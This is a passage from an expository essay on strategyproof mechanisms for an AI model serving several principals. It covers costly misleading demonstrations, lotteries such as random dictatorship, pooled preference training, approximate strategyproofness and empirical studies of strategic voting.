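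The bounds also need correcting for people with more than one favourite. Suppose X and Y are each worth $450 to Ana, and Z is worth $100. If Chloe works on Z, Ana should work on whichever of X and Y Ben chooses. Both projects are her favourites, so neither choice misrepresents her, but her best choice depends on the others however high β is. So the bounds guarantee that people will work on one of their favourites, but not that everyone has a dominant strategy.

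Work that takes many steps needs a larger correction. In the model, the demonstrations and the robot's response are both sequences of *T* steps, and one misleading step may influence the robot's whole response, so the possible gain is *T* × *M*. Suppose a month has 20 working days, each worth a twentieth of the monthly value, and the assistant counts only the project each person works on first. Misleading the assistant on the first day costs Ana $5β and can gain her $67, so it pays until β reaches about 13. But the printed bound is 7, because the daily values give an *M* of $35 and a γ of $5.

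The bound β > *TM*/γ does hold if γ is now the smallest amount by which any inferior sequence falls short of the best one. In the example, this bound is 140. Designers can lower it considerably by choosing a mechanism that takes all the work into account. If the assistant takes each person's vote to be the project they spend the most days on, Ana has to spend 11 days on Y to change her vote, which is no longer worthwhile for her once β exceeds about 1.2.

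### How often misleading work still pays

Even a modest work weight makes misleading the assistant less attractive. Fickinger and colleagues consider plurality voting with three people and three options, where each person's values add up to 1. They find that raising the work weight β from 0 to 1 cuts the share of possible preferences that would sometimes give a person a reason to vote falsely from a third to a ninth.

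The general formula follows from a little geometry. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be a person's values for her best, middle and worst option. A false vote can help her only if the other two people work on her middle and worst options. Honest work then produces a tie, worth (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3 = 1/3 on average, while working on the middle option makes it win. She gains *b* − 1/3 and loses β(*a* − *b*), so misleading work pays if

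*b* − 1/3 > β(*a* − *b*).

All the preferences with this ranking form a triangle, with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The points at which the gain equals the loss lie on a straight line through the corner (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This line divides the triangle's area in the same proportion as it divides the opposite side, where *c* is 0 and *b* runs from 0 to 1/2. It meets that side at *b* = (1/3 + β)/(1 + 2β), and misleading work pays for any larger *b*. The share of preferences for which it pays is therefore

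1 / (3(1 + 2β)).

The formula gives 1/3 when β is 0 and 1/9 when β is 1, as in the later paper. (The earlier paper gives 1/9 as the share of preferences that become safe when people demonstrate instead of voting, but the formula gives 2/9.) If three people's preferences are drawn independently and evenly, the chance that none of them could ever gain by lying rises from 30 percent when β is 0 to 70 percent when β is 1.

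The share never reaches zero, but at a β of 10 it is only 1/63, and the people who might still mislead the assistant are almost indifferent between their top two options. Someone whose values add up to $1,000 might mislead it only if her second choice is within $16 of her favourite. What the assistant learns about her is then only slightly false, though the others may care a great deal about which of the two options it chooses.

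### Grids and levers

Fickinger and colleagues also varied β in their gridworld. When it was above about 100, the strategic person's best path was the honest one.

We can infer little about other settings from the threshold of 100, because it depends on the units used to measure the features. To find the best path, the program weighs the value of the person's own path against a penalty, which is the squared distance between the path's features and the features that would bring the robot to her ideal. If the designers measured every feature in units half as large, the feature counts and the value of her path would double, but the penalty would quadruple. The threshold would then rise to about 200 without any change in what people want.

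The earlier paper studies a simpler setting based on the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between levers that give different rewards. In Fickinger and colleagues' version, several people take turns operating a robot. They know what each lever is worth to them, but the robot observes only which levers they pull. After each person has had *T* turns, the robot pulls one lever itself. More turns therefore have the same effect as a higher β.

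Suppose a person pulls her favourite lever on less than a fraction *q* of her turns. She loses at least (1 − *q*)*T* times the gap between her favourite and the next best. She can't gain more than the full value of her favourite from the robot's final pull. So she does better to be honest throughout if

*T* > (value of her favourite) / ((1 − *q*) × gap).

If Ana's values are scaled to add up to 1, her favourite is worth 0.5 and the gap is 0.1. With more than 50 turns, any plan in which she pulls her favourite less than 90 percent of the time is worse than honesty.

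The robot needs fewer turns if it counts each person's most-pulled lever as her vote. To change her vote, a person must pull a false lever on about half her turns. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that she will be honest if the number of turns, *T*, is greater than 2*C*/ε, where *C* is the most that any lever can be worth and ε is the smallest allowed gap. Ana needs more than ten turns.

Both arguments treat the other people's pulls as fixed, but here people can react to what they have seen. Everyone also receives something from every pull, whoever makes it. If Ben offered to pull Ana's favourite lever from now on in return for her pulling his once, that one insincere pull could gain her much more than the robot's final choice could. Hiding everyone's pulls from the other people until the end, and showing them to the robot only then, would keep such deals from being self-enforcing.

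### What honest work leaves out

If β is high enough that Ana, Ben and Chloe all work honestly, the assistant learns only their favourites and faces the same three-way tie as in an honest plurality vote. When β was below 2/3, Ana misled the assistant by working on Y for a month, which led it to the best project. Making her honest therefore costs the group $250 on average.

Watching for longer doesn't help if people never make mistakes, because they work on their favourites every month and the assistant keeps seeing the same three projects. Fickinger and colleagues prove in their earlier paper that with several people, the total loss from relying on favourites can grow in proportion to the time the robot spends acting. In our example, the loss would average $3,000 after a year.

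A high β makes this hard to avoid. Above the bound, everyone works on their favourite project under any mechanism, so the designers can't learn more from a single choice of project by changing how the assistant responds to it. VCG reveals more about people's preferences because it lets them pay more for a project they want more. Ana can't show how strongly she prefers X through her work, because working on X is best for her whether she prefers it to Y by $1 or $400.

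Richer work can show how much people care. Suppose Ana divides 42 days among the three projects, and her return from each is her value for it times the square root of the days she spends on it, so each extra day on a project adds less than the one before. Her best division is 25 days on X, 16 on Y and one on Z. An assistant that knew this formula could infer from this division that her values are in the ratio 5:4:1.

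But such work is also easier to distort. Moving one day from Y to X would reduce the total value of Ana's work by only 0.03 percent. If the assistant estimated everyone's values this way and chose the project with the highest total, she could make X win by moving 13 days, which would reduce the value of her work by 7.7 percent. When people can vary their work smoothly, a small enough exaggeration loses them almost nothing, so γ is close to zero and the bound on β becomes useless.

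Work also can't show whether Ana cares more than Ben. Doubling all her values would double what she gains from her own work and from the assistant's action, so her best choice would stay the same. To compare how much people care, the assistant needs a further assumption. In the lever setting, Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's values add up to the same total, as Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's do.

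### Drawing out full rankings

To learn more than favourites, Fickinger and colleagues let the robot decide when work pays off. From this point, *M* stands for the number of possible actions. Their mechanism runs for up to *M* rounds, and in each round *t* everyone takes a turn:

- If a person chooses an action she hasn't chosen before, the robot carries it out, she receives its value, and the action scores 1/*t* points.
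- If she repeats an earlier choice, the robot does nothing and the action scores nothing.
- After each round, the robot may stop and pick its final action completely at random. The probability of stopping is 1 − 2^(−1/*M*), which makes the chance of completing every round exactly one half.
- If the robot completes every round, it draws the final action with odds proportional to the points.

With three projects, there is a 21 percent chance of stopping after each round. Ana would choose X, then Y, then Z. She wants her favourite first because the process may stop and because, as Fickinger and colleagues assume, people care more about rewards that come sooner. The scores also give her a reason to put her favourites first.

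The scores alone are enough. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) credits Umang Bhaskar and colleagues with pointing out that this lottery is strategyproof when people submit rankings. Each person gives out one point, half a point, a third of a point and so on, and does best by giving the most to the option they like best. The assistant could therefore ask Ana, Ben and Chloe for rankings instead of spending up to nine turns on work in which it might carry out each project three times.

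The printed version of the work mechanism also allows a kind of manipulation that a ballot wouldn't. In the last round, Ana could repeat an earlier choice so that Z never receives her third of a point. If each turn is worth as much as the final project, this gains her about $12 on average and costs her the $100 she would get from Z, so she won't do it. But someone who places no value on her last choice loses nothing by withholding its points. Giving the missing points to whichever option a person hasn't chosen would fix this in the last round.

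The mechanism's guarantee concerns *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare that a mechanism delivers on average. Fickinger and colleagues show that the distortion grows no faster than √(*M* log *M*), building on Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, who proved that the same lottery over rankings has a distortion of at most

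2√(*M*(ln *M* + 1)).

Their proof assumes that each person's values add up to 1. An option in position *k* on someone's ranking can then be worth at most 1/*k* to them, because the *k* − 1 options above it are worth at least as much. So an option's welfare can't exceed its score. With *n* people, the scores total at most *n*(ln *M* + 1).

If the best option has a score of at least *n*√((ln *M* + 1)/*M*), the draw by points selects it often enough to meet the bound. If its score is lower, its welfare must be lower too. Half the time, the robot picks an option completely at random, which gives an average welfare of *n*/*M*, so the bound still holds.

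For small numbers of options, this guarantee is weaker than that of always choosing at random, whose distortion is at most *M*:

| Number of options | Guarantee for the lottery | Guarantee for choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 | 3 |
| 15 | 14.9 | 15 |
| 100 | 47 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 178 | 1,000 |

A strategyproof mechanism based on rankings can't do much better in the worst case. Ebadian and colleagues report that Bhaskar and colleagues proved any such mechanism has a distortion of at least order √(*M* log *M*). Ebadian and colleagues found a rule that achieves order √*M*, the best possible for any rule based on rankings, but it isn't strategyproof. Boutilier and colleagues show that without the assumption that everyone's values have the same total, even lotteries can have a distortion of order *M*.

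Rankings don't separate the three projects in our example. Each project is one person's first choice, another's second and another's third, so all three score 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and the lottery gives each a one-in-three chance. Only information about how much people care would favour Y.

The lottery does little better when the rankings do favour Y. Suppose Chloe ranks the projects Z, Y, X and values them at $550, $300 and $150, as in the earlier example of preferences that fit a line. Y is now worth $1,400 to the group and has the most points, but the robot chooses it only about 35 percent of the time, while the median rule would choose it every time. The lottery's average welfare is $1,010, compared with $1,000 for a random choice.

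### Other theories of costly lying

Economists were studying mechanisms that penalize or prevent lying long before anyone applied them to robots. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies *partial verification*, in which the messages a person can send depend on the truth. For example, a buyer in an online marketplace may be able to pretend that she arrived later than she did, but not earlier.

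Kephart (2017) and Kephart and Conitzer (2021), both titled *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, consider lies that are possible but cost money or effort. Partial verification is the special case in which every lie is either free or infinitely costly. Fickinger and colleagues describe their model as a soft version of partial verification, because misleading work becomes more costly the further it is from a person's best work.

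Fickinger and colleagues argue that pranksters wouldn't have taught the chatbot Tay to post racist comments if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. Those consequences would probably have stopped the pranksters. But they would also discourage people who sincerely enjoy crude jokes from showing it, and the chatbot would learn that they prefer polite conversation. Kephart's basic model doesn't cover these people, because it assumes that reporting the truth costs nothing. A cost encourages honesty only if it falls on misleading behaviour and not on honest behaviour that looks the same.

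Lies that take effort also affect the revelation principle, under which a clerk who acts on honest reports can replace any mechanism. If Ana has to spend a month on Y to influence the assistant, the clerk can get her the same result without the work. But that work also deterred others from making the same claim.

Kephart illustrates the problem with a buyer, Beth, who wants to accept fresh or decent produce and reject rotten produce. The seller, Pam, gets $20 if Beth accepts. For $10, Pam can use dyes and scents to make decent produce look fresh or rotten produce look decent. Making rotten produce look fresh costs $30. If Beth accepts anything that doesn't look rotten, Pam disguises rotten produce as decent and makes $10. If Beth instead accepts only produce that looks fresh, Pam disguises decent produce but not rotten produce, and Beth makes the right decision every time. No mechanism under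 which Pam is always honest can achieve this, because it would have to accept produce that looks decent.

The honest mechanism fails because two small lies cost less than one large one. It costs $20 in total to make rotten produce look decent and decent produce look fresh, but $30 to make rotten produce look fresh directly. Kephart proves that if small lies never cost less in total than the large lie they replace, and designers can adjust payments, then designers lose nothing by considering only honest mechanisms.

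The condition is much stricter when designers can't use payments. If every lie is possible at some finite cost, the revelation principle holds in general only if all of a person's lies cost the same. Misleading work doesn't meet this condition, because Ana loses $100β by working on Y and $400β by working on Z. So when β is below the bound, designers can't assume that the best mechanism is one in which people are honest.

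A weaker form of the principle survives. The assistant could ask Ana for her preferences, then tell her to do the work she would have done under the original mechanism. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) does this with a version of the revelation principle that Roger Myerson published in 1982. Kephart points out that designers can't learn from this version which work to ask for, and finding out can be very hard. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when the ordinary revelation principle fails under partial verification, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard, even if there are only two outcomes and everyone has the same preferences between them. No known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently.

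## The case for accepting chance or a little manipulation

Each escape considered so far requires the principals to have preferences that follow a pattern, money or influence to spend, or work of their own that they care about. If Ana, Ben and Chloe have none of these, they could still choose the project by chance. Or they could keep an ordinary voting rule and tolerate some lying, as long as lies gain little or a useful lie is hard to work out.

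### Drawing one principal at random

Under *random dictatorship*, the assistant draws one principal by fixed odds and does the project named on that person's ballot. Ana's ballot matters only if she is drawn, and then she wants it to name X, so honesty is a dominant strategy. With equal odds, naming Y instead loses her a third of the $100 gap between them, or about $33 on average, whatever the others do. Under majority voting or VCG, a lie often doesn't change the outcome, so a careless principal may lose nothing by it.

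With equal odds, average welfare is $1,000, compared with $1,250 for Y. Giving Ben better odds would narrow the gap, but if the assistant used the reports to decide who deserves better odds, people would have a reason to lie again.

Whether the missing $250 counts as waste depends on how we compare people:

| | Average value of the draw | Value of Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 333 | 400 | +67 |
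| Ben | 333 | 700 | +367 |
| Chloe | 333 | 150 | −183 |

Chloe would rather have the draw. No other way of dividing the odds among X, Y and Z would make one of the three people better off without making another worse off. Someone who refuses to weigh Ben's dollars against Chloe's can therefore defend the draw as efficient. That defence fails when everyone would prefer a shared second choice to the draw, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

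A single draw can also give someone a poor result. If Chloe is picked, Ana gets a project worth only $100 to her. Luck evens out somewhat over time, and the chance that Chloe is never picked in twelve monthly draws is below 1 percent.

### How close a lottery comes to a vote

People who are used to a particular voting rule might accept a lottery that usually gives a similar result. In *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, Procaccia (2010) looked for strategyproof lotteries of this kind. For rules that award points, his method draws one ballot at random and picks each option with probability proportional to the points that ballot gives it. Under plurality, each ballot gives one point to one option, so the method is random dictatorship with every voter equally likely to be drawn.

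This lottery does well when one option has nearly all the votes, because it usually picks that option. It also does well when the votes are evenly spread, because any option it picks has about as many votes as the leader. The worst case lies in between. With *m* options, Procaccia's formula implies that the chosen option has, on average, at least

2 / (√*m* + 1)

times as many votes as the leader. This is 73 percent with three options and 18 percent with 100. He proved that no strategyproof lottery can do better than order 1/√*m*.

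For some other rules, lotteries help very little. The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. When there are many options, the best strategyproof lottery can guarantee only about half of the winner's Borda points, and a completely random choice already guarantees half. The same is true of Copeland's rule, which counts how many other options each one beats in a majority vote. For the maximin rule, which judges an option by its worst head-to-head result, Procaccia found that no strategyproof lottery gives a useful guarantee.

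These results concern points, which may be a poor measure of welfare. *Truthful approximations to range voting* (2013) notes that Procaccia considered only goals definable from rankings. X, Y and Z have one vote each, so the lottery does as well as possible by the plurality measure, yet it is worth $250 less than Y.

### One model in place of a lottery

Wojtowicz and colleagues apply random dictatorship to an AI model that makes many decisions, each between two options. As in the median method, the value of an option to a person is a weighted sum of the option's features.

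The researchers summarise a model's effect on people's welfare in one *impact vector*. For each decision, they subtract ½ from the model's probability of choosing the first option, then multiply the result by the difference between the two options' features. The impact vector is the average over all the decisions the model will face. Its dot product with a person's weights gives her benefit from the model, compared with tossing a coin every time.

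Suppose half of an assistant's decisions are between a shorter and a longer reply, and half are between a funnier and a plainer one. The two replies in each pair differ by one unit of brevity or humour. If the assistant picks the shorter reply 80 percent of the time and the funnier one 40 percent of the time, its impact vector is (0.15, −0.05). If Ana gives brevity a weight of 2 and humour a weight of 1, she gets 2 × 0.15 − 1 × 0.05 = 0.25 more than she would from coin tosses.

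Because benefits add up across decisions, the principals can vote on each decision separately. A vote shows only which option someone prefers, so claiming to care intensely has no effect, and voting for the worse option can't help. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is strategyproof under any rule in which an extra vote never lowers an option's chances. Majority rule meets this condition, and so does a rule under which the model picks each option in proportion to its share of the votes. If two of three principals prefer the shorter reply, the model gives it two-thirds of the time. On average, this second rule has the same effect as random dictatorship.

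Nobody has to hold the draw, because models already choose with some randomness. The designers can instead build a single fixed model that gives each person the same average benefit as the lottery, though its odds on each decision may differ. If the lottery's average effect is at the limit of what any model can achieve, as when everyone agrees about every decision, a model can only come very close to matching it.

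Gibbard's limits on lotteries don't rule out issue-by-issue majority voting, because restricting preferences to weighted sums excludes many that his theorem allows. But Ana, Ben and Chloe have to choose one project for the month, and their majority votes between the projects form a cycle, so separate votes don't help them and only the draw applies to their problem.

The draw can lead to large losses when one person cares far more than the others. Suppose an action would be worth $10 each to Ana and Ben but cost Chloe $1,000. Random dictatorship takes the action two-thirds of the time, for an average total loss of $653. Deciding by coin toss would lose $490 on average, and never acting would lose nothing. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever the odds of drawing each person, random dictatorship achieves an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare under some preferences.

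Their measure is stricter than the one used so far because it counts only the improvement over choosing a project at random. Random dictatorship does no better than that for Ana, Ben and Chloe, so it scores zero instead of 80 percent.

To see how large the loss is with real preferences, the researchers used four sets of human choices. They estimated each person's weights from that person's own answers and then calculated what random dictatorship with equal odds would lose:

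| Subject of the choices | Average lead of the majority option, in percentage points | Share of the possible improvement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 66 | 15.7% |
| Which of two AI responses is better | 60 | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 52 | 31.0% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41 | 41.8% |

Forty-two percent of the improvement is a lot to give up for honesty, even though Wojtowicz and colleagues describe these losses as limited and the worst case is much worse. Disagreement explains much of the loss. If 70 percent of people prefer one option and everybody cares equally, the lottery picks it 70 percent of the time and gets only 40 percent of the possible improvement over a coin toss. A majority vote would get all of that improvement and is also strategyproof in this setting, but the experiments didn't include one.

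When people chose consistently, the lottery spread benefits more evenly among them than the other methods tested. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who compared AI responses would have done better with coin tosses.

These calculations estimate how much welfare is lost by using an honest rule. They assume the recorded choices are sincere, so they can't test whether people would be honest under that rule. They also depend on the weighted-sum model. When the researchers let the value of each feature rise or fall along a curve, predictions improved on both measures only for the kidney choices. Ignoring the curves reduced welfare by at most 4 percent on any dataset.

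### When pooled training rewards honesty

Ordinary training from human feedback pools everyone's comparisons and ignores who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the resulting model has the same effect as a lottery that draws a labeller for each decision and copies the choice she would make. Whether this rewards honesty depends on how consistently the labellers choose.

Suppose Ana mildly prefers shorter replies and picks them 73 percent of the time. Ben and Chloe mildly prefer longer ones and each pick the shorter reply 27 percent of the time. If each person supplies a third of the labels, the trained model gives the shorter reply 42 percent of the time. If Ana instead picks the shorter reply every time, the figure rises to 51 percent. The more she exaggerates her preference, the more she gains. If Ben and Chloe respond by always picking the longer reply, the model gives the shorter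 one 33 percent of the time.

At that point, every label is a vote for one side, so nobody can exaggerate further. Pooled training has become issue-by-issue voting, which is strategyproof. If each person's share of the labels is the same on every question, it is random dictatorship.

Kleine Buening and colleagues found that two other training methods reward lying, but those methods estimate each labeller's weights separately, so a labeller who claims an enormous weight on one feature can outweigh everyone else. In pooled training, her influence on a question never exceeds her share of the labels.

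The two papers also allow different reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues let a labeller choose as though she had any weights at all, and they define honesty as choosing with one's natural degree of inconsistency. By that definition, Ana lies when she always picks the reply she prefers, though most people wouldn't call it lying. Wojtowicz and colleagues study the limiting case, in which people are perfectly consistent and can only choose sides.

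Collecting more data doesn't lead to that limiting case either. With more comparisons, a method can measure Ana's 73 percent more accurately, but she still has a reason to turn it into 100. Reaching the limit requires her individual choices to become more certain. As they do, honest pooled training approaches random dictatorship exponentially fast, though more slowly for people who are nearly indifferent on some questions.

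Real training departs from this ideal in other ways. The equivalence holds only if the training questions have the same mix as the decisions the model will later face, and a commonly used penalty on large parameters pulls the model away from the lottery. If colleagues can rate as many responses as they like, the one who rates the most also gets the best odds in the lottery.

### Tolerating small gains from lying

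Perhaps people won't bother to lie for a small gain. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, put each person's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and call a rule ε-strategyproof if no lie can raise anyone's expected value by more than ε. This leeway doesn't help rules without chance, because when a lie changes the winner, the person lying might value the old winner at 0 and the new one at 1, and so gain a full 1.

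Birrell and Pass use chance to turn any voting rule into an ε-strategyproof one. For each option, their method counts how many ballots would have to change for that option to win under the original rule. The original winner gets the best odds, and every other option's odds fall steadily with the number of changed ballots it needs, so no single ballot can shift the odds by much.

In an election with 100 million voters and three candidates, the method can limit the gain from lying to 0.001 and guarantee a winner within 12,500 votes of the correct one. With three colleagues and a looser limit of 0.1, the formula guarantees a project within 122 ballots of the correct one, which excludes no project because there are only three ballots. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all named Y in a plurality vote with alphabetical tie-breaking, the method would choose Y only 33.7 percent of the time.

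A cleverer method might do better, but no method can make each ballot matter as little among three people as it could among millions. Suppose the assistant always does X when all three rank X first, and always does Y when all three rank Y first. If they switch from X to Y one at a time, at least one switch must raise Y's chance by a third or more. Among 1,000 people, each switch could raise it by only a thousandth. Birrell and Pass also prove that if the permitted gain shrinks faster than 1/*n* in a group of *n* people, only Gibbard's mixtures remain.

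*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) relaxes the requirement differently, by limiting what each person knows. It requires honesty to be nearly optimal in a large enough group for anyone who sees the others' reports as independent random draws in which every report is possible. Honesty needn't be nearly optimal against every particular set of reports.

They illustrate the difference with an auction with two units for sale per bidder, all at the same price. If one bidder knew that everyone else wanted exactly two units at $100 each, she could ask for only one. Supply would then exceed demand, and the price would fall to zero. In a large auction with realistic uncertainty, she has almost no chance of affecting the price, so she may as well be honest.

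Azevedo and Budish prove that the gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people, under rules that treat everyone alike and never make anyone prefer another person's outcome to their own. A vote on a shared project never causes such envy, because everyone gets the same project. So even plurality voting is nearly strategyproof in a very large group, mainly because one ballot rarely changes the result. But 1/√*n* is 0.025 for 1,600 people and 0.58 for three. The Wharton School, which uses a mechanism of this kind to allocate courses, told its students not to think strategically because each was only one of 1,600. That reasoning doesn't apply to a group as small as Ana's.

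The assumption about knowledge also fits a small team badly, because colleagues usually have some idea of what the others want. If Ana is sure that Ben and Chloe will vote honestly, she gains $67 by lying. If she knew nothing about their preferences and thought they were equally likely to vote for any project, she would do better to vote honestly, even in a group of three. An honest plurality vote would then be worth $407 to her on average, and a vote for Y only $363.

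### Making lies hard to compute

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed another defence, that even if profitable lies exist, voters may be unable to find them. They constructed a voting rule for which finding one is NP-hard. Bartholdi and James Orlin later proved the same for the single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest votes and passes those votes to the next choice on each ballot.

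Manipulation can be NP-hard even if it is easy in typical cases. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) studies the typical case by assuming that all rankings are equally likely. It shows that with three options, under any rule that is not close to being a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with a probability that shrinks no faster than 1/*n* as the number of voters, *n*, grows.

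*The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extended the idea to four or more options for rules that treat all options alike, and *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) removed that condition. A voter who wants to manipulate the result can randomly shuffle four neighbouring options on her ballot. The chance that this helps her may be small, but it falls only polynomially as voters and options are added, so a computer that keeps trying random shuffles should find one that helps in a reasonable time.

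The proven minimums are far too low to describe a small team. For three people and three options, Mossel and Rácz's formula gives a value below 10⁻¹⁵⁰, though they did not try to find the best possible figure. Counting directly is more useful. Under plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking, somebody has a reason to lie in 36 of the 216 combinations of rankings for Ana, Ben and Chloe, or one in six.

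Friedgut and colleagues thought the computational defence might still have some value, because real preferences aren't evenly spread over all rankings and perhaps only a few voters can find a useful lie. But they also point out that it can't stop a single voter when there are few options. With three projects, Ana has only five false rankings to try. With ten, she has about 3.6 million, but an ordinary computer can check them all if the voting rule is quick to calculate.

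Suppose each principal has a capable AI helper. NP-hardness limits the helper too, so a vote over a long list of options might occasionally be too hard for it to manipulate. But it only needs to find a lie that works in the current vote, which it can do without a method that works in every case. For a robot that learns by feature matching, Fickinger and colleagues' program already finds misleading demonstrations in polynomial time. Easy access to computing power also weakens the argument for tolerating small gains from lying, because Birrell and Pass rely partly on the effort of working out a lie to keep people honest. Their other reasons, a reluctance to lie and uncertainty about how others will vote, don't depend on computing power.

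A helper may also reduce that uncertainty. If it can read the channel where Ben and Chloe discuss the projects, it can estimate their rankings and test Ana's possible ballots against them. Secret ballots wouldn't prevent this, because the helper would be relying on what Ben and Chloe had already said in the channel.

Helpers may also differ in quality. According to Azevedo and Budish, one advantage of strategyproof rules is that people who can't work out a strategy are no worse off for it. If only Ben's helper can find lies that benefit its user, a computational barrier will stop Ana and Chloe from manipulating the rule, but not Ben.

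## Do people misreport, and do they stop when honesty is the best strategy?

Every escape from the theorem has a drawback, whether in welfare, money or information. That drawback is worth accepting only if people would often lie under an ordinary rule and would stop once lying couldn't help them. Both conditions are hard to check, because researchers usually can't see people's true preferences any better than an assistant can. Arianna Degan and Antonio Merlo proved in 2009 that for any single set of votes, some set of sincere preferences can explain it, so evidence of lying has to come from something besides the votes.

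### Being willing to lie and having a reason to

German elections avoid this problem because each voter casts two votes. The list vote goes to a party and largely determines its share of seats in parliament, so nearly everyone does best by voting for the party they prefer. The candidate vote elects a local representative by plurality, so supporters of a candidate with no chance of winning do better by voting for someone else.

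*On the Extent of Strategic Voting* (Spenkuch, 2013) compared candidate votes with party-list votes, precinct by precinct, in the federal elections of 2005 and 2009. If everyone voted sincerely, a candidate's share would be about ten points higher in precincts where their party's list share was ten points higher. For candidates with no chance of winning, it was only about six and a half points higher, which implies that roughly 35 percent of their supporters voted for someone else. Supporters did this more often when they had an acceptable second choice, and in elections that people saw as critical. If they had all voted sincerely, about one district in ten would have had a different winner.

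Many of the other 65 percent may not have thought about who could win. But *Expressive vs. strategic voters* (Spenkuch, 2018) found that voters don't divide neatly into sincere and strategic types, so a designer can't assume that someone who was honest last month will be honest this month.

*Inferring Strategic Voting* (Kawai and Watanabe, 2013) reports a much lower figure for Japan. It calls a voter *strategic* if she considers which candidates might tie for first place, and a vote *misaligned* if it goes to anyone but the voter's favourite. A strategic voter whose favourite is a serious contender usually votes for that favourite, so her vote isn't misaligned.

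Kawai and Watanabe compared similar towns in different electoral districts to tell the two apart. Suppose two liberal towns have similar populations, but one is in a liberal district and the other is in a conservative district where the liberal candidate can't win. If everyone were sincere, the towns would vote alike. If the second town votes heavily for the centrist, some of its liberals are probably voting strategically. Kawai and Watanabe estimate that between 63.4 and 84.9 percent of voters were strategic, but only 1.4 to 4.2 percent cast misaligned votes.

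The German and Japanese figures are compatible, because Spenkuch counts only people whose favourite had no chance. If such people made up a tenth of an electorate and 35 percent of them voted for someone else, 3.5 percent of all votes would be misaligned. Most voters seem willing to misreport, or at least to consider it, but few have a reason to.

Even a few misaligned votes can change results when races are close, as many were in the 175 seats Kawai and Watanabe (2010) studied. In that earlier draft, which has slightly different estimates, they calculated that one party would have won 17 to 40 more of those seats if everyone had voted sincerely.

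These elections are a poor guide to how often Ana, Ben and Chloe would lie. One vote among thousands almost never decides a seat, so a voter who sticks with a hopeless candidate loses almost nothing. Among three people, a single vote often decides the outcome, and under plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking, somebody has a reason to lie in one in six combinations of rankings. But colleagues may ask each other how they voted, and being caught lying could be embarrassing.

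Laboratory elections are closer in scale to a group sharing one assistant. Robert Forsythe, Roger Myerson and colleagues ran small three-candidate elections under plurality rule in the 1990s. Kawai and Watanabe report that participants in these experiments voted strategically, and did so more often when they could see polls or the results of earlier votes. People who discuss their plans in an office channel get much the same information.

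### Rules that reward honesty, and people who lie anyway

A strategyproof rule makes honesty the best strategy, but experiments with payments suggest that people often misreport anyway. In 2000, Greg Attiyeh, Robert Franciosi and Mark Isaac tested the pivotal mechanism, the form of VCG in which people pay only if they change the result, and found that participants seldom reported their true values. In 2001, Toshiji Kawagoe and Toru Mori found that more people were honest when they had a detailed table of the payoffs.

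Part of the difficulty is that lies under this mechanism often have no consequences. Given Ben's and Chloe's current values, Ana could report anything from $0 to just under $850 for project X and still get Y and pay nothing. She could exaggerate for months and only discover the mistake when the others' values changed and exaggerating cost her money.

Timothy Cason and colleagues tested this explanation in 2006. They compared the pivotal mechanism with a Groves payment for choosing a point on a line. Under the Groves payment, any misreport moves the chosen point and so lowers the person's payoff, and participants played their dominant strategy clearly more often.

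Auctions show a similar pattern. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This is VCG for a single item, so the dominant strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. In a 1993 experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, only 27 percent of bids matched the item's value to the bidder, while 67 percent were too high and 6 percent too low. But the errors were usually small. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed the bids from the published summaries and put the average error at about 5.6 percent of the average value.

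The largest body of evidence comes from matching, where people rank schools or jobs and a procedure assigns each person one place. Strategyproof procedures are possible here because researchers assume people care only about their own place, which rules out most of the preferences the theorem allows. That assumption fails for a shared project, but the experiments still show whether people recognise that honesty is their best strategy.

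Under the *Boston* procedure, which the city's public schools once used, each school permanently accepts applicants who ranked it first before considering anyone else. A student who ranks a popular school first and doesn't get in may find her second choice already full, so she may do better to rank a safer school first. *Deferred acceptance* removes this risk because schools accept applicants only provisionally. A student rejected by one school can still displace someone with lower priority at the next school on her list, so students lose nothing by ranking schools in their true order.

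Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, collected the rates of honesty in earlier experiments with people:

| Procedure | Strategyproof for applicants? | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship: people choose in a random order | Yes | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 30–72% |
| Top trading cycles: people trade their priorities | Yes | 56–96% |
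| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance: some people give up priorities that don't help them | No | 65–70% |

The ranges come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. But one experiment, by Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten, tested both versions of deferred acceptance. Between 45 and 55 percent of participants were honest under the strategyproof version, and 65 to 70 percent under the adjusted version, where lying sometimes gets a participant a better result. Participants may have struggled to see how to exploit the adjusted version, or preferred its results.

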